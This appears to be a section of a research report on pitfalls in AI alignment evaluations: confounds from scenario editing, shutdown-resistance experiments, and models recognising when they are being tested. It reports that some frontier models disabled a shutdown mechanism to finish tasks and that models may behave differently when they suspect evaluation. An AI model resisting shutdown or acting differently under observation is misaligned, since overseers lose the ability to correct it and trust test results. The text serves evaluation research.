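Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send an urgent email opposing a decision about buying computer chips. The latest Claude models in the study almost always sent it when their goals did not conflict. When there was a conflict, they often did not send the email, but in many cases they asked the user for clarification, which could be a reasonable response to a tense situation.

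The way researchers develop a scenario can also create a false effect. Suppose they keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the agent misbehaves, and then delete the threat. Misbehaviour will probably decrease even if the threat never mattered, because they adjusted everything else with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

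Experiments on shutdown raise a similar question about motives. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several of which sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown and where that instruction appeared. If the models had only misunderstood the instruction, making it completely clear should have stopped them. Palisade Research found that clearer instructions made the behaviour less common, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the mechanism. This doesn't show that those models had a goal of self-preservation, because they may have put more weight on finishing the task. Announcing the shutdown only after the task is complete would help separate the two motives.

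### When the agent recognises a test

A model may recognise an edited scenario as a test and behave differently than it would in normal use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could bias results either way. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences.

There is good evidence that models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probes would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional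 alignment tests as in real use.

We know much less about how far recognition changes what models do, because these figures don't measure that. Järviniemi and colleagues provide one small piece of direct evidence. They varied the name of the tag in which a model was told to write its reasoning, including one name common in published alignment tests. Using that name slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable group of models.

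One way to measure the effect is to combine an edit to the scenario with a statement about who is asking. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists suitable pairs of openings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Suppose an agent misbehaves in these proportions of runs:

| | With threat | Without threat | Effect of threat |
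|---|---|---|---|
| "Real user" | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| "AI evaluator" | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

In this invented case, anyone who tested the agent only with the second opening would miss most of the threat's effect. But if the agent doesn't believe the first opening, even the 8 points could be an underestimate.

More realistic scenarios can make models much less likely to recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulations of ordinary use brought all three measures of test awareness to within 2.6 times their level in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model called Beam said it was being tested about as often in safety tests as in normal use, except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. But the report adds that a model may recognise a test without saying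 so.

Even when a scenario is realistic, its original and edited versions can differ in how much they make the model suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts, threats, oversight and the usefulness of an action all affected how often Claude 4.5 models said they were being tested, in some cases roughly doubling the odds. A change in behaviour after such an edit could therefore be due to the edited feature, greater suspicion, or both. Comparing how often the model mentions a test in each version can reveal some differences in suspicion, but not those the model doesn't express.

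A situation that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal may also be unusual, however well someone writes it. This hardly matters for the unnecessary searches, since any user might paste a stray reference tag in front of a sum, but it matters more when the test requires an agent to come across someone's email about a plan to replace it.
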